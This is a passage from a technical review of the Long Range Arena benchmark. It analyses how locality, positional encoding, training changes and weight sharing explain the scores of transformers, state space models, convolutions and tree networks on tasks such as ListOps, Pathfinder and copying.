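Miralles-González and colleagues express each result as a share of MEGA's accuracy, so 72.28% on Pathfinder becomes 75%. Guessing would score 52% on the same scale. The network beat chance by 22 points and MEGA beat it by 46, so the network achieved about half of MEGA's gain. Their statement that kernels of 61 come close to the best results on all tasks is therefore too generous for Pathfinder.

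### What a ListOps score means

ListOps needs its own baseline, because some answers are much more common than others. *ListOps* (2018), which introduced the original, shorter version, describes it as a balanced ten-class problem. In the LRA version, the outermost operation reveals a lot about the answer. The MAX of ten random digits is 9 with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. MIN favours 0 in the same way, and the median is most often 4.

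Miralles-González and colleagues calculated what a model could score by exploiting this. A model that always answered 0, or always answered 9, would be right about 17% of the time. A model that used only the outermost operation, answering 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN and 4 for the median, would be right about 36% of the time.

The scores of the 2020 transformers cluster at almost exactly these two levels. Tay and colleagues thought the split might show that some forms of attention handle hierarchical data better than others, and suspected that Performer and the Linear Transformer were poorly suited to it. A simpler reading is that the weaker group had learned to give one constant answer and the stronger group had learned to read the first operation. Matching scores don't prove that the models followed these rules, but Performer moved from the lower level to the upper one when Xiong and colleagues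 retrained it, which fits this reading. Scores at the upper level are very weak evidence of how well a model relates distant brackets.

The fourth operation, SUM_MOD, adds its operands and keeps the last digit, so [SUM_MOD 7 8 4] gives 9. A single 9 determines the answer to a MAX, but SUM_MOD has no such shortcut because changing any operand by one changes the answer. When SUM_MOD is the outermost operation, all ten answers are about equally common.

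Miralles-González and colleagues found that a transformer with about 63% accuracy still guessed at random on expressions whose outermost operation was SUM_MOD. On the others, it seemed to have learned when to reject the most common answer and choose a higher or lower one. If the four operations are equally common in the outermost position, a model that guesses on SUM_MOD and is perfect on everything else would score 77.5%. Under the same assumption, an overall score of 63% corresponds to about 81% on the three easier operations.

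So even a top score on ListOps doesn't mean that a model can evaluate the expressions. S4, SGConv and MEGA score between 59% and 64% and may share this weakness, though the breakdown covers only one transformer.

A kernel of 5 beats the 36% rule by nine points, a kernel of 31 by 17, and MEGA by 27. A short kernel can recognise the outermost operation, since nothing comes before it, and pooling can combine that with a tally of digits and small inner expressions. The ten points between the kernel of 31 and MEGA probably require connecting brackets that are further apart. Miralles-González and colleagues leave open how much of the rise to 63% comes from local patterns.

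### Other tests with a limited range

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion for the image tasks but not for Text. In 2022, *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* trained DSS, a simplified relative of S4, with kernels of 128 positions instead of kernels as long as the input.

| DSS kernel | ListOps | Text | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
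| Full length | 60.6 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| 128 positions | 51.6 | 75.4 | 83.8 | 65.1 | chance |

Accuracy barely fell on Image but dropped 20 points on Pathfinder, and DSS could no longer solve Path-X. DSS is causal, so with the shortened kernels each layer could look back only 128 positions, which is four rows of a Pathfinder drawing but one row of a Path-X drawing. The trained full-length kernels fit this pattern. On Image, 95% of them had their largest weight within the first 66 positions, compared with the first 1,269 on Path-X.

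A model can lose accuracy when its kernels are shortened even if the task doesn't need long ones. The shortened DSS lost nine points on Text, but the task can't need kernels longer than 128, because the 2025 convolutions do better than the full-length DSS while reaching only eight bytes to each side. The shortened DSS either lost something it relied on or trained less well.

*mGRADE* (2025) provides a test with a different design. The model of that name combines convolutions, whose spacing it learns, with a gated recurrence, which keeps a running memory and decides at each step how much of it to replace. Its developers trained the parts separately, with similar numbers of parameters:

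| Model | ListOps | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 39.6 | 85.3 | chance |
| Convolutions with learned spacing | 43.8 | 86.2 | chance |
| Gated recurrence | 62.5 | 66.0 | chance |
| Both combined | 61.9 | 87.1 | 94.9 |

The convolutions account for nearly all of the Image score, and the recurrence for all of the ListOps score. Pathfinder needs both, which makes sense if a model first has to find the dashes and then carry information along the path. The combined model still failed on Path-X.

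*WaveSSM* (2026) reports a similar division for a state space model with a strong bias towards local features. The model beat S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, but some versions failed on Pathfinder and none succeeded on Path-X. Its developers suspect a trade-off between locality and capturing the very long dependencies in those two tasks.

### Closing the gap without pretraining

Miralles-González and colleagues also offer an explanation for the low scores of transformers. They think the LRA has too few examples for such a flexible model, which has no built-in preference for the patterns that matter and so picks up accidental ones. If that is right, more varied training data should help transformers a lot and state space models very little. They changed the training for each task accordingly:

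- For Image, they altered the training pictures with a standard set of transformations.
- For ListOps, they shuffled the operands, since none of the four operations depends on their order. Even the short example in the benchmark's paper, with six operands on the outside and two and five inside the inner brackets, can be written in 6! × 2! × 5! = 172,800 ways.
- For Pathfinder, they added the two easier sets of drawings that come with the benchmark and that most researchers leave out. They cut the number of epochs from 200 to 67 to keep the number of training steps the same, and tested only on difficult drawings.
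- For Text and Retrieval, they corrupted 30% of the bytes and had the model restore them while it learned the labels. The training loss is the plain sum of the two errors, so there is no separate pretraining stage.

| Model | Training changes | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary | No | 43.90 | 69.73 | 85.34 | 58.84 | 67.09 | 64.98 |
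| Transformer, rotary | Yes | 62.90 | 90.33 | 90.80 | 88.15 | 96.28 | 85.69 |
| Transformer, added sinusoids | Yes | 47.55 | 88.47 | 87.06 | 85.52 | 92.81 | 80.28 |
| Transformer, learned positions | Yes | 41.30 | 64.49 | 83.31 | 67.87 | 90.48 | 69.49 |
| S4 | No | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 84.03 |
| S4 | Yes | 56.00 | 91.01 | 90.73 | 89.59 | 93.61 | 84.19 |
| MEGA | No | 63.14 | 90.43 | 91.25 | 90.44 | 96.01 | 86.25 |
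| MEGA | Yes | 61.15 | 90.92 | 91.32 | 87.60 | 94.78 | 85.15 |

The changes raised the rotary transformer's average by almost 21 points, to slightly above the 84.86 that Amos and colleagues had reached with self-pretraining. Unlike the transformer, S4 and MEGA did not need the changes. S4 gained 0.16 points and MEGA lost 1.10, a drop that Miralles-González and colleagues put down to an imperfect copy of MEGA's original training.

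It is less clear whether the help worked by preventing overfitting. The best evidence that it did comes from the shuffled operands and altered pictures, which only add variety and accompanied gains of 19 and 29 points. The other two changes may also make learning easier. Miralles-González and colleagues note that a model picks up the signal faster from the easier drawings, and that restoring missing bytes teaches it to rely on neighbouring ones. They don't publish training accuracies, so the two effects are hard to separate.

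The scores also don't belong in the same ranking as standard LRA results, because they rely on data augmentation, which Tay and colleagues deliberately left out of the benchmark to keep comparisons simple. Augmentation can also add knowledge that the benchmark's rules exclude. For example, a model trained on a photograph of a frog and its mirror image, both labeled as frogs, learns something about the layout of pictures. On Pathfinder, augmentation gave the transformer three times as many drawings to learn from.

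The positional encoding matters too. Learned position vectors start out random, with no relation between neighbours, and they did badly on Text and Image even with the improved training. Rotary encoding made less difference than Miralles-González and colleagues suggest when they call it critical. In their table, added sinusoids came within four points of it on every task except ListOps, where they trailed by 15. ListOps accounts for more than half of the difference between the two encodings' average scores.

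### A convolution that chooses its own kernel

State space models and SGConv restrict their kernels, and Miralles-González and colleagues wanted to know whether good scores depend on those restrictions. They used gMLP, a network without attention that its designers had proposed for language in 2021. A gMLP layer computes new features at each position and splits them into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂. It mixes the second half along the sequence and multiplies the result into the first:

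Z₁ ⊙ (WZ₂ + b)

W is a table with one weight for each pair of positions. The original designers found that trained tables had nearly the same weight for all pairs the same distance apart, which makes them convolutions. Miralles-González and colleagues built this constraint in from the start, so the model learns a kernel as long as the sequence, with no formula generating its weights and no decay.

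With the improved training, the averages over the five tasks were 85.98 for gMLP, 84.61 for S5 and 84.19 for S4. gMLP also scored highest of all these models on Pathfinder, with 97.26%. The paper concludes that the design of state space models only made learning more efficient on these tasks and did not make the models better at using distant information.

The kernels are less free than that suggests, because each layer learns only two separate kernels (four on ListOps) and repeats them across 256 features. This sharing is another way to avoid the excess of parameters that Li and colleagues had warned about. The experiment shows that kernels needn't be designed to decay, but it doesn't rule out that decay is useful, because the kernels may have learned to decay during training and the paper doesn't describe their learned shape. The paper also doesn't include gMLP without the training changes,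 so we don't know how much dropping the restrictions would hurt performance under ordinary LRA conditions.

### Three measurements that seem to disagree

Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that most LRA performance comes from short-range dependencies. Two earlier findings appear to contradict this. In 2020, trained transformers had high attention spans on every task. In 2023, Zimerman and Wolf found that narrowing the attention of their LaS models lowered accuracy on all four tasks they tried.

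The attention span describes one trained transformer, whose accuracy on Text was only 64%. The convolutions show that nearly all the information it needed was available within eight bytes. A high span on this task therefore reflects the transformer's failure to find the useful nearby bytes.

Narrowing a LaS model's attention also removes nearby information, because attention doesn't cross from one block to the next. In blocks of 128 bytes, about 88% of 17-byte stretches fall entirely inside one block. In blocks of 32 bytes, only half do, and the rest are cut in two. A convolution slides along the text, so it covers every stretch whole. A LaS model with small blocks can therefore lose accuracy on Text even though the task needs only short phrases.

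If any network succeeds with a short reach, the task doesn't require a longer one. A failure doesn't prove that the task does, because a better design might still succeed with the same reach. Networks with a short reach succeeded on Text and Retrieval, so those tasks don't require a longer one, except perhaps for the last point or two of accuracy. The Image result is nearly as conclusive, if a third of the picture counts as short range.

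For Pathfinder, all the evidence is of the second kind, but it comes from four different designs. The 2025 convolutions, the shortened DSS, the convolutional part of mGRADE and the LaS model in blocks all did badly. Together, these results are good evidence that using information from many rows away helps on this task. ListOps is in between, since short kernels can achieve perhaps 60% of MEGA's lead over the 36% rule.

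Miralles-González and colleagues did not test Path-X because they lacked the computing power. It has the longest inputs of any task and, judging from the DSS kernels, is the most likely to need distant information. "Most of the performance" is a fair description of the results on Text, Retrieval and Image, but these are only three of the benchmark's six tasks.

This mostly supports the locality explanation, since a model that favours nearby elements has an advantage on tasks that depend on them. The theory that such models build distant dependencies out of local ones could still be true for Pathfinder, which requires both kinds of dependency.

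### Proposals for a replacement

*Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (2024) compared models' rankings on the LRA with their rankings at detecting malicious software from long files. The average LRA score didn't correlate with performance on any of the malware tasks, although scores on the LRA tasks correlated strongly with one another. This is consistent with the LRA tasks rewarding a common bias that other tasks with long inputs don't.

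Miralles-González and colleagues call for a redesign of the benchmark but leave that work to others. They recommend synthetic tasks like Pathfinder, in which the designer can set how far apart the relevant elements are. They advise against natural language because it is hard to find text problems that need distant information and take little compute. They suggest simplified artificial languages instead. They also want standard training methods that limit overfitting, so that a benchmark can measure how well a model uses distant information separately from how much data it needs.

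An earlier paper, *Simplifying and Understanding State Space Models with Diagonal Linear RNNs* (2022), addressed a different weakness, which is that a single label for a sequence of thousands of elements gives a model very little to learn from. It turned ListOps and Path-X into tasks that require an answer at every position. The change would also make it much harder to score well on ListOps by reading only the outermost operation.

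*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a benchmark closer to what Miralles-González and colleagues asked for. It generates artificial sequences from layers of correlated random variables, so its designers can control how strongly elements depend on each other at each distance. They plan to use it to find the point at which each architecture starts to fail.

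The LRA is still in use despite this. *LapMerge* (October 2026) tests a method of merging tokens on the benchmark's standard data and splits. The paper attributes Pathfinder's difficulty to distracting paths that make local clues useless, which agrees with the small-kernel results.

Benchmarks for language models have a similar problem. *MesaNet* (2025) finds strong signs that some popular ones either let models do well with short-range heuristics or are so hard that the scores are mostly noise. Two newer benchmarks are designed to control for this. *100-LongBench* (2025) lets researchers set the input length and separates a model's skill with long texts from its general ability. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) varies the difficulty of simple tasks along several dimensions until frontier models struggle. Both test pretrained large language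 models, so they can't replace the LRA for its original purpose of comparing small models trained from scratch.

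## 2024 to 2026: Tests on recall, Mamba and synthetic hierarchies

If the LRA mostly rewards combining nearby elements, its scores should be a poor guide to tasks that require retrieving an exact item from far back in the input. Transformers do beat state space models on several such tasks, which reverses the LRA ranking.

### Copying a string

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained models to repeat a string of random letters exactly. They compared transformers with Mamba, a newer state space model, at about 160 million parameters each, and with an LSTM, an older recurrent network, at about 40 million. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba, and the LSTM didn't learn the task at all.

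In another test, the models trained until they could perfectly copy strings of up to 50 letters, then had to copy strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that any model with a fixed-size state must eventually fail at copying. Such a model has to write the copy from its hidden state alone, and each value of the state leads to one output. If the state can take |S| values, the model can reproduce at most |S| different strings. An alphabet of D letters has Dᴸ strings of length L, so for random strings the error rate is at least

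1 − |S|/Dᴸ

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, and there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model can copy at most 6% of the strings. The memory it needs to copy a string grows in proportion to the string's length. A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps vectors for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the input.

The proof doesn't explain the experiments, because Mamba had enough room for the string. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, and a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold over twenty times as much. Mamba's difficulty was in learning to store and read the string.

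To find the next letter, the transformer takes the last few letters it has written (a local step), looks for the same sequence in the original string (a distant one), and outputs the letter that follows. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences in the strings, accuracy did not begin to fall until the repeats were five letters long, which is consistent with the model matching about five letters at a time.

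They also designed a positional encoding for this method that restricts some attention heads to the most recent tokens and leaves others unrestricted. With this encoding, transformers trained on 50-letter strings copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Even copying therefore benefits from a bias towards nearby positions, provided that some heads can still attend to all earlier tokens.

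The transformer's advantage also depends on its positional encoding. Rotary encoding did much worse on long strings than ALiBi or no positional encoding. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer to copy sequences of 2 to 10 tokens. It failed completely on sequences of 16 to 20, though using ALiBi helped somewhat. They then tuned the shapes of the transformer's nonlinear functions for each of several simple tasks, but the benefits rarely carried over to other tasks.

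### What copying adds to the LRA scores

S4 had earlier beaten a transformer on a task that resembles copying, in which the model had to reproduce a random signal after a delay of 1,000 steps. Because this delay never changes, a kernel with a single large weight at distance 1,000 solves the task. In copying, the distance back to the right letter equals the length of the string, which varies between examples, so no fixed kernel works for every length. Attention can instead find the letter by its context.

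Jelassi and colleagues used a lookup task to show how much the order of information matters. The model receives a text and a short key, and must output the tokens that follow the key in the text. When the key comes after the text, a recurrent model has to store the whole text before it receives the key, and Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training. If the key comes first, the model can store it and ignore whatever doesn't match. Mamba and the LSTM then handled longer texts perfectly and beat some of the transformers.

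The LRA is closer to the version with the key first. The question is the same for every example in a task, so a model can learn in advance what to look for, and it only has to choose among two or ten classes. A compressed running summary may be enough to judge a film review, but it isn't enough to reproduce one. A model can therefore score well on the LRA and still recall exact details poorly.

The same weakness appears in language models. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had 70 or more entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba predicted text slightly better than transformers of the same size, so neither its perplexity nor its predecessors' success on LRA would have revealed the problem.

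### Associative recall and the learning rate

Associative recall is a simpler test of the same ability. The model reads pairs such as A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1, then receives a key such as C and must answer 7. Transformers usually solve it with two attention heads in successive layers. The first copies information from each token to the next, so the position holding 7 also stores the fact that C came before it. The second searches the whole sequence for the position that stores C and retrieves the 7. As in copying, this search depends on the local step before it.

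*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) covers a version of associative recall with several questions per sequence and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. Earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent models could solve this task only if their hidden dimension was about as large as the sequence length. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the comparison with a finer search over learning rates, in a project of more than 3,000 training runs. Two-layer transformers solved the task at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates but close to perfect within a narrow range, which the earlier search had partly missed. With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its hidden dimension.

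Some of Mamba's apparent memory problem was thus an optimisation problem. Hyena, a model based on long convolutions, still trailed transformers at small widths after the same tuning. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), however, reports that pure state space models were surprisingly insensitive to the learning rate on a related recall task, although some mixed models made up mostly of state space layers performed best only within a narrow range of rates. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) reports that Mamba-2 recalls much better than the original Mamba even with the same state size, which is further evidence that capacity is not the only limit.

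Depth also changes the ranking. A one-layer transformer failed at any width, while a well-tuned one-layer Mamba succeeded. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that adding a simple convolution let the one-layer transformer succeed too, presumably because the convolution links neighbouring tokens, which otherwise takes a layer of attention. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that trained Mamba models also rely on their short convolutions for this step. Locality helps with recall but isn't enough, since Hyena and H3, an earlier state space model, failed in the same study.

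### Why language models lose accuracy in long inputs

Pretrained transformers retrieve well from short texts but often do worse as texts grow, which superficially resembles the LRA problem. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of input length separately from that of its contents. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random place and ended with a question about the code. The rest was either neutral filler, such as random numbers, or similar sentences that gave codes for 51 nouns.

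Qwen2.5-1.5B kept an accuracy of at least 96% on texts of up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was neutral. With similar sentences in the same positions, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

The softmax may explain this. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 10 and 32,000 filler tokens have scores of −3. The relevant token gets 93% of the attention, because e¹⁰ is far larger than 32,000 × e⁻³. A second token with a score of 10 reduces this to 48%. Liu measured the attention on the relevant sentence in five models, over about 126,000 trials. The logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how well a model predicted the code on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the logarithm of text length explained at most 8%.

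But nearly all the damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. A model that split its probability evenly between the two codes would lose ln 2, or 0.69, on Liu's scale. With one contradicting sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37, so ambiguity accounts for perhaps half of the loss. Similar sentences about other nouns had little effect. The experiment is good evidence that adding neutral text does little harm to retrieval, but weaker evidence that harmless-looking distractors do a lot of harm.

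Liu found two cases in which length or position did matter. Hiding the filler from attention while keeping the original position numbers lowered retrieval accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, apparently because the model had not seen such gaps in position numbers during training. Adding 4,096 tokens of blank space to multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. The retrieval results cover one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters.

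These causes only partly resemble those proposed for the LRA. An untrained transformer spreads its attention over every pixel because it hasn't learned which ones matter. Liu's models had learned to ignore neutral text, but failed when several sentences matched the question. A stronger preference for nearby positions would not help Liu's models, because the answer could be anywhere in the text.

### Mamba and its low LRA scores

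Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, provides a different test of the locality explanation. It descends from S4 and does well in language modelling but poorly on the LRA. Yu and Erichson compared it with earlier state space models and with B2S6, their repaired version of Mamba, in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025).

| Task | Mamba | S7 | S4 | S4D | B2S6 |
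|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.02 | 63.77 | 59.60 | 60.47 | 63.85 |
| Text | 82.98 | 87.22 | 86.82 | 86.18 | 88.32 |
| Retrieval | 72.14 | 91.80 | 90.90 | 89.46 | 91.44 |
| Image | 69.82 | 61.14 | 88.65 | 88.19 | 88.81 |
| Pathfinder | 69.26 | 65.62 | 94.20 | 93.06 | 95.93 |
| Path-X | 67.32 | 61.50 | 96.35 | 91.95 | 97.90 |
| Six-task average | 66.59 | 71.82 | 86.09 | 84.89 | 87.71 |

Mamba's average is nearly 8 points below the 74.28 that Amos and colleagues obtained from a rotary transformer trained from scratch, though the training settings differ. Mamba's ListOps score is barely above what a model can get by reading only the outermost operation.

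S4D, the diagonal form of S4, updates its state in the same way at every step. With A = −1, each step multiplies the old state by e^(−Δ), where Δ is a learned step size. Mamba instead calculates the step size from the current input:

Δₖ = softplus(w·uₖ + b)

Here uₖ is the input vector, w and b are learned, and softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive. The layer keeps 99.9% of its old state when the step size is 0.001, and 14% when it is 2. Mamba can therefore ignore unimportant words and forget old material when a new topic begins. It also uses the input to calculate how to write to the state and read from it.

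Yu and Erichson identified three problems with this design on the LRA. One is that Mamba uses the same writing and reading rules for all its features, whereas S4D learns separate ones. They proved that a single Mamba layer with fixed step sizes can't approximate every continuous function of a sequence, however wide it is, while a single S4D layer can. Real Mamba models have many layers and variable step sizes, so the proof doesn't show they can't solve the LRA. But making S4D share its rules in the same way lowered its accuracy on Image from about 88% to below 80%, which suggests the sharing matters in practice.

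Another problem is that what Mamba forgets depends on the content of its inputs. In S4D, an input's influence on the final output depends on its position, not its content. In Mamba, one large input can erase nearly everything before it or have almost no influence itself, depending on its direction relative to w. Yu and Erichson tested this with sequences in which the answer depended on the first input, the middle was all zeros and the last input was random noise. Mamba failed when the first input was small and the noise was large, while S4D was unaffected. Content-dependent forgetting suits language, in which a few words carry most of the meaning, but it is harder to see why a pixel's brightness should make a model forget the rest of an image.

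The scores of S7, another state space model with input-dependent updates, fit this account well. S7 beats S4 on the three symbol tasks but scores 27 to 35 points lower on the picture tasks.

The remaining problem is unstable training. Yu and Erichson observed that one training step can turn an accurate Mamba model into one that does no better than guessing. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the ratio of Mamba's gradient for a step-size parameter to S4D's grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length. Path-X sequences are 16 times as long as those in Pathfinder, so this ratio would be at least four times as large if the scaling holds at those lengths.

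### What the repair shows about position

B2S6 divides the features into blocks, each with its own input-dependent rules. It also adds a learned term, different for each feature, that writes every input to the state regardless of its content. It uses complex numbers, which allow the memory to oscillate as it fades, and a lower learning rate for the step sizes. Yu and Erichson tested some of these changes separately on pictures from the Image task, using four-layer models with 128 features:

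| Blocks | All changes | Without the added term | With real numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.56 | 71.77 | 47.82 |
| 8 | 87.19 | 81.54 | 53.81 |
| 128 | 85.32 | 84.79 | 56.45 |

Using complex instead of real numbers makes the largest difference, adding more than 33 points with eight blocks. The real-number version also has a memory that fades with distance, yet it scores only 54%, so fading alone is not enough. Complex numbers also let the memory oscillate, which may help because a pixel's vertical neighbours recur every 32 positions, and a purely fading memory can't give them more weight than the positions in between. But the ablation may exaggerate the effect, since Mamba uses real numbers and still scores 69.82% on Image in the main comparison.

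Mamba's low scores show that the LRA problem isn't specific to softmax attention. In both Mamba and attention, the influence of one position on another depends heavily on content. In the successful models, distance affects that influence in a consistent way even before the models have learned anything about content. This supports a positional explanation, but a broader one than a preference for nearby positions, because Mamba's memory also fades as new inputs arrive, yet it still scores low.

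The repair doesn't test this idea cleanly, because it changes the width, number system and learning rate as well as how the model writes to memory, and the rate of forgetting still depends on the input. Unstable training could also explain part of the original gap.

The ranking is different in language modelling. Yu and Erichson trained models of about 250 million parameters on the same text and measured perplexities of 20.98 for B2S6, 21.08 for Mamba and 25.67 for S4D. The fixed memory that helps S4D with pixels is a disadvantage with words. The B2S6 results suggest that one model can combine fixed and input-dependent updates.

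### A grammar with a known tree

Zimerman and Wolf's claim that successful layers build distant dependencies from local ones is hard to test on the LRA, because nobody controls how much hierarchy its tasks contain. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, generated artificial sequences whose hierarchy they knew exactly. Each hidden symbol expands into a fixed number of symbols on the level below, with a choice of m equally likely rules. A small grammar of this kind might include the rules

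- X → P Q or R P
- P → a b or b c
- Q → c a or a a
- R → c c or b b

Starting from X, one possible tree is

```
        X
      /   \
     P     Q
    / \   / \
   a   b c   a
```

and the model receives only the letters a b c a. No two hidden symbols can produce the same pair, so "ab" always comes from P. "Bc" also comes from P, which means that "ab" and "bc" are synonyms, and replacing one with the other doesn't change the odds of any letter outside the pair. A learner can discover the hidden symbol P by noticing this.

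Cagnetta and colleagues hid the last letter and trained networks to predict it. The correlation between two letters weakens with each link of the tree that separates them, so detecting a more distant relationship takes more data. They calculated how many examples a learner needs to use the hidden structure up to depth ℓ. Apart from a factor common to both designs, the number is m^(2ℓ+1) for a transformer and m^(ℓ+2) for a convolutional network. With m = 4, this gives

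| Depth ℓ | Transformer | Convolutional network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 16 |

The convolutional network's structure exactly matched the grammar's tree. Each symbol had two branches, so each filter covered two positions and then moved on by two. In "abca", it combined "ab" and "ca" but not the "bc" in the middle. The next layer combined the results in the same way. Local connections help here because each filter receives exactly the symbols that share a parent, and each layer undoes one level of the grammar.

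The network also uses the same weights at every position. Once it has learned from the pairs nearest the missing letter that "ab" and "bc" both mean P, it can apply this everywhere. It can then relate the missing letter to distant hidden symbols, which correlate with it more strongly than distant letters do. The transformer apparently has to relearn the synonyms at each distance, using the weaker correlations with letters.

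Experiments with four-layer networks on 16-letter sequences agreed with both formulas. In every experiment, accuracy improved in stages as the networks learned to use more distant parts of the tree.

Cagnetta and colleagues separated locality from weight sharing by training a network with the same local connections as the convolutional network but different weights at each position. It kept up with the convolutional network for the first two stages, then slowed to the transformer's rate of improvement. Local connections helped early on, but the convolutional network's lasting advantage came from using the same weights at every position. State space models and long convolutions also share weights across positions, so weight sharing may explain some of the success that researchers credit to locality.

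It is uncertain how far this applies to the LRA. The transformers in the experiment used learned position vectors, which also did badly on some LRA tasks, and rotary encoding might make it easier to reuse a rule at different positions. The convolutional networks had an advantage because the group boundaries were built into them. The task was also to predict a letter rather than classify a whole sequence. However, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn such grammars level by level from labels alone.

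*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removed the fixed group boundaries by letting each symbol expand into either two or three others. If the small grammar above also had the rule R → a b c, the letters "abc" could be a single R or a P followed by the start of something else. The learner must then work out which letters belong together, and it may need information from further away. In the paper's theory, the amount of data needed to identify the top symbol still grows only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules. Both convolutional networks and transformers behaved as predicted, so a network doesn't need to be built to match the tree to learn a hierarchy from adjacent symbols.

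### Tree-structured networks on ListOps

ListOps, an LRA task, allows a similar comparison. In *Recursion in Recursion*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) compared networks that repeatedly merge neighbouring vectors until one remains. In a balanced tree, the network merges positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, whatever they contain. This gives it a strong bias towards both hierarchy and nearness. In a learned tree, the network scores every adjacent pair, merges the highest-scoring one, and repeats. It keeps several candidate trees in case an early merge was wrong.

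The balanced tree scored 85.69% on the LRA's Text task and 90.78% on Retrieval, far higher than ordinary transformers trained from scratch had scored in most earlier studies. But Miralles-González and colleagues' flat convolutions, which relate only nearby letters, did about as well or better, so these scores aren't evidence that the tasks need a hierarchy.

The answer is clearer on ListOps. The first column of scores in the table is for models trained on the LRA version. The other columns are for models trained only on expressions of up to 100 symbols, with at most five operands per operation.

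| Model | LRA ListOps, normal training | Mostly short expressions | 900 to 1,000 symbols | LRA ListOps, short training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 59.3 | 72.33 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| MEGA | 63.14 | 75.45 | 24.7 | 25.8 |
| Balanced tree | 55.15 | 59.18 | 31.5 | 38.25 |
| Learned tree | – | 99.9 | 99.5 | 79.5 |
| Learned tree in chunks | 59.0 | 99.72 | 97.1 | 61.65 |

The learned tree reached 79.5% on the LRA's test expressions without training on any LRA examples, while MEGA scored 63.14% after normal training on the LRA data. The balanced tree beat the best flat convolution on this task by only about two points. Hierarchical processing therefore helps on ListOps mainly when the hierarchy follows the brackets.

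Finding the right tree is itself difficult. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) reports that accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols rose from 37.9% to 86.7% when a similar network kept several candidate trees instead of committing to one.

Learning the tree is also slow and memory-intensive. Processing 100 expressions of 1,500 to 2,000 symbols took 10.5 minutes and 11 GB of memory, while S4D took 0.05 minutes and 0.14 GB. To reduce both, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea built a version that learns trees only within chunks of about 30 symbols and joins the chunks in a fixed order. This version did slightly better on the LRA test after training on short expressions (61.65%) than after training on the LRA's own long ones (59.0%). Adding short expressions to the LRA training set raised its score to 64.1% but left S4D's at 59%. Even a network designed to find the structure seems to learn it poorly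 from long expressions with a single label each.

### When related parts are not adjacent

Splitting an input into fixed chunks groups tokens by position, which can break up the input's hierarchy. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea give the example of cutting MAX(1,2,3,4) into "MAX(1", "2,3,4" and ")". The numbers in the middle chunk are adjacent, but the network can't process them correctly without the operation, which is in the first chunk. To reduce this problem, the chunked model first passes information between chunks through an S4D layer.

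Nesting can separate related parts by any distance. In [MAX 2 [MIN 8 5 …] 9], the inner expression might be 300 symbols long. The 9 is next to the inner closing bracket, but it belongs with MAX and 2 at the start. A preference for nearby positions wrongly links the 9 to the inner expression. A network that follows the brackets reduces the inner expression to one value first, which brings the 2 and the 9 close together in the sequence, as they already were in the expression's tree.

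## 2026: Why labels alone do not teach attention to look nearby

A transformer could in principle learn which positions belong together, but on most LRA tasks it fails to do so when trained on labels alone. In May 2026, Coser and colleagues traced much of this failure to the query and key matrices, which determine where each position attends. They did this by separately testing the parts of self-pretraining, the method Amos and colleagues had used to make transformers match S4's performance.

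The study's models are about as small as those of 2020. The Image model has three layers and 64 features, and the Pathfinder model has four layers and 128 features. Both add sines and cosines to the input to mark position, and average the final vectors before classifying. The study leaves out Path-X because it requires too much computation. Each score is the highest held-out accuracy a run reached at any point, so all the scores are slightly too high.

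### Attention left at random

In one test, Coser and colleagues froze attention at its random starting values and trained the rest of the network on the labels. If training on labels normally improves attention, freezing it should lower accuracy. Accuracy did not fall on four of the five tasks, and on Image it rose from 50.3% to 53.5%. On the fifth task, Pathfinder, it fell to chance.

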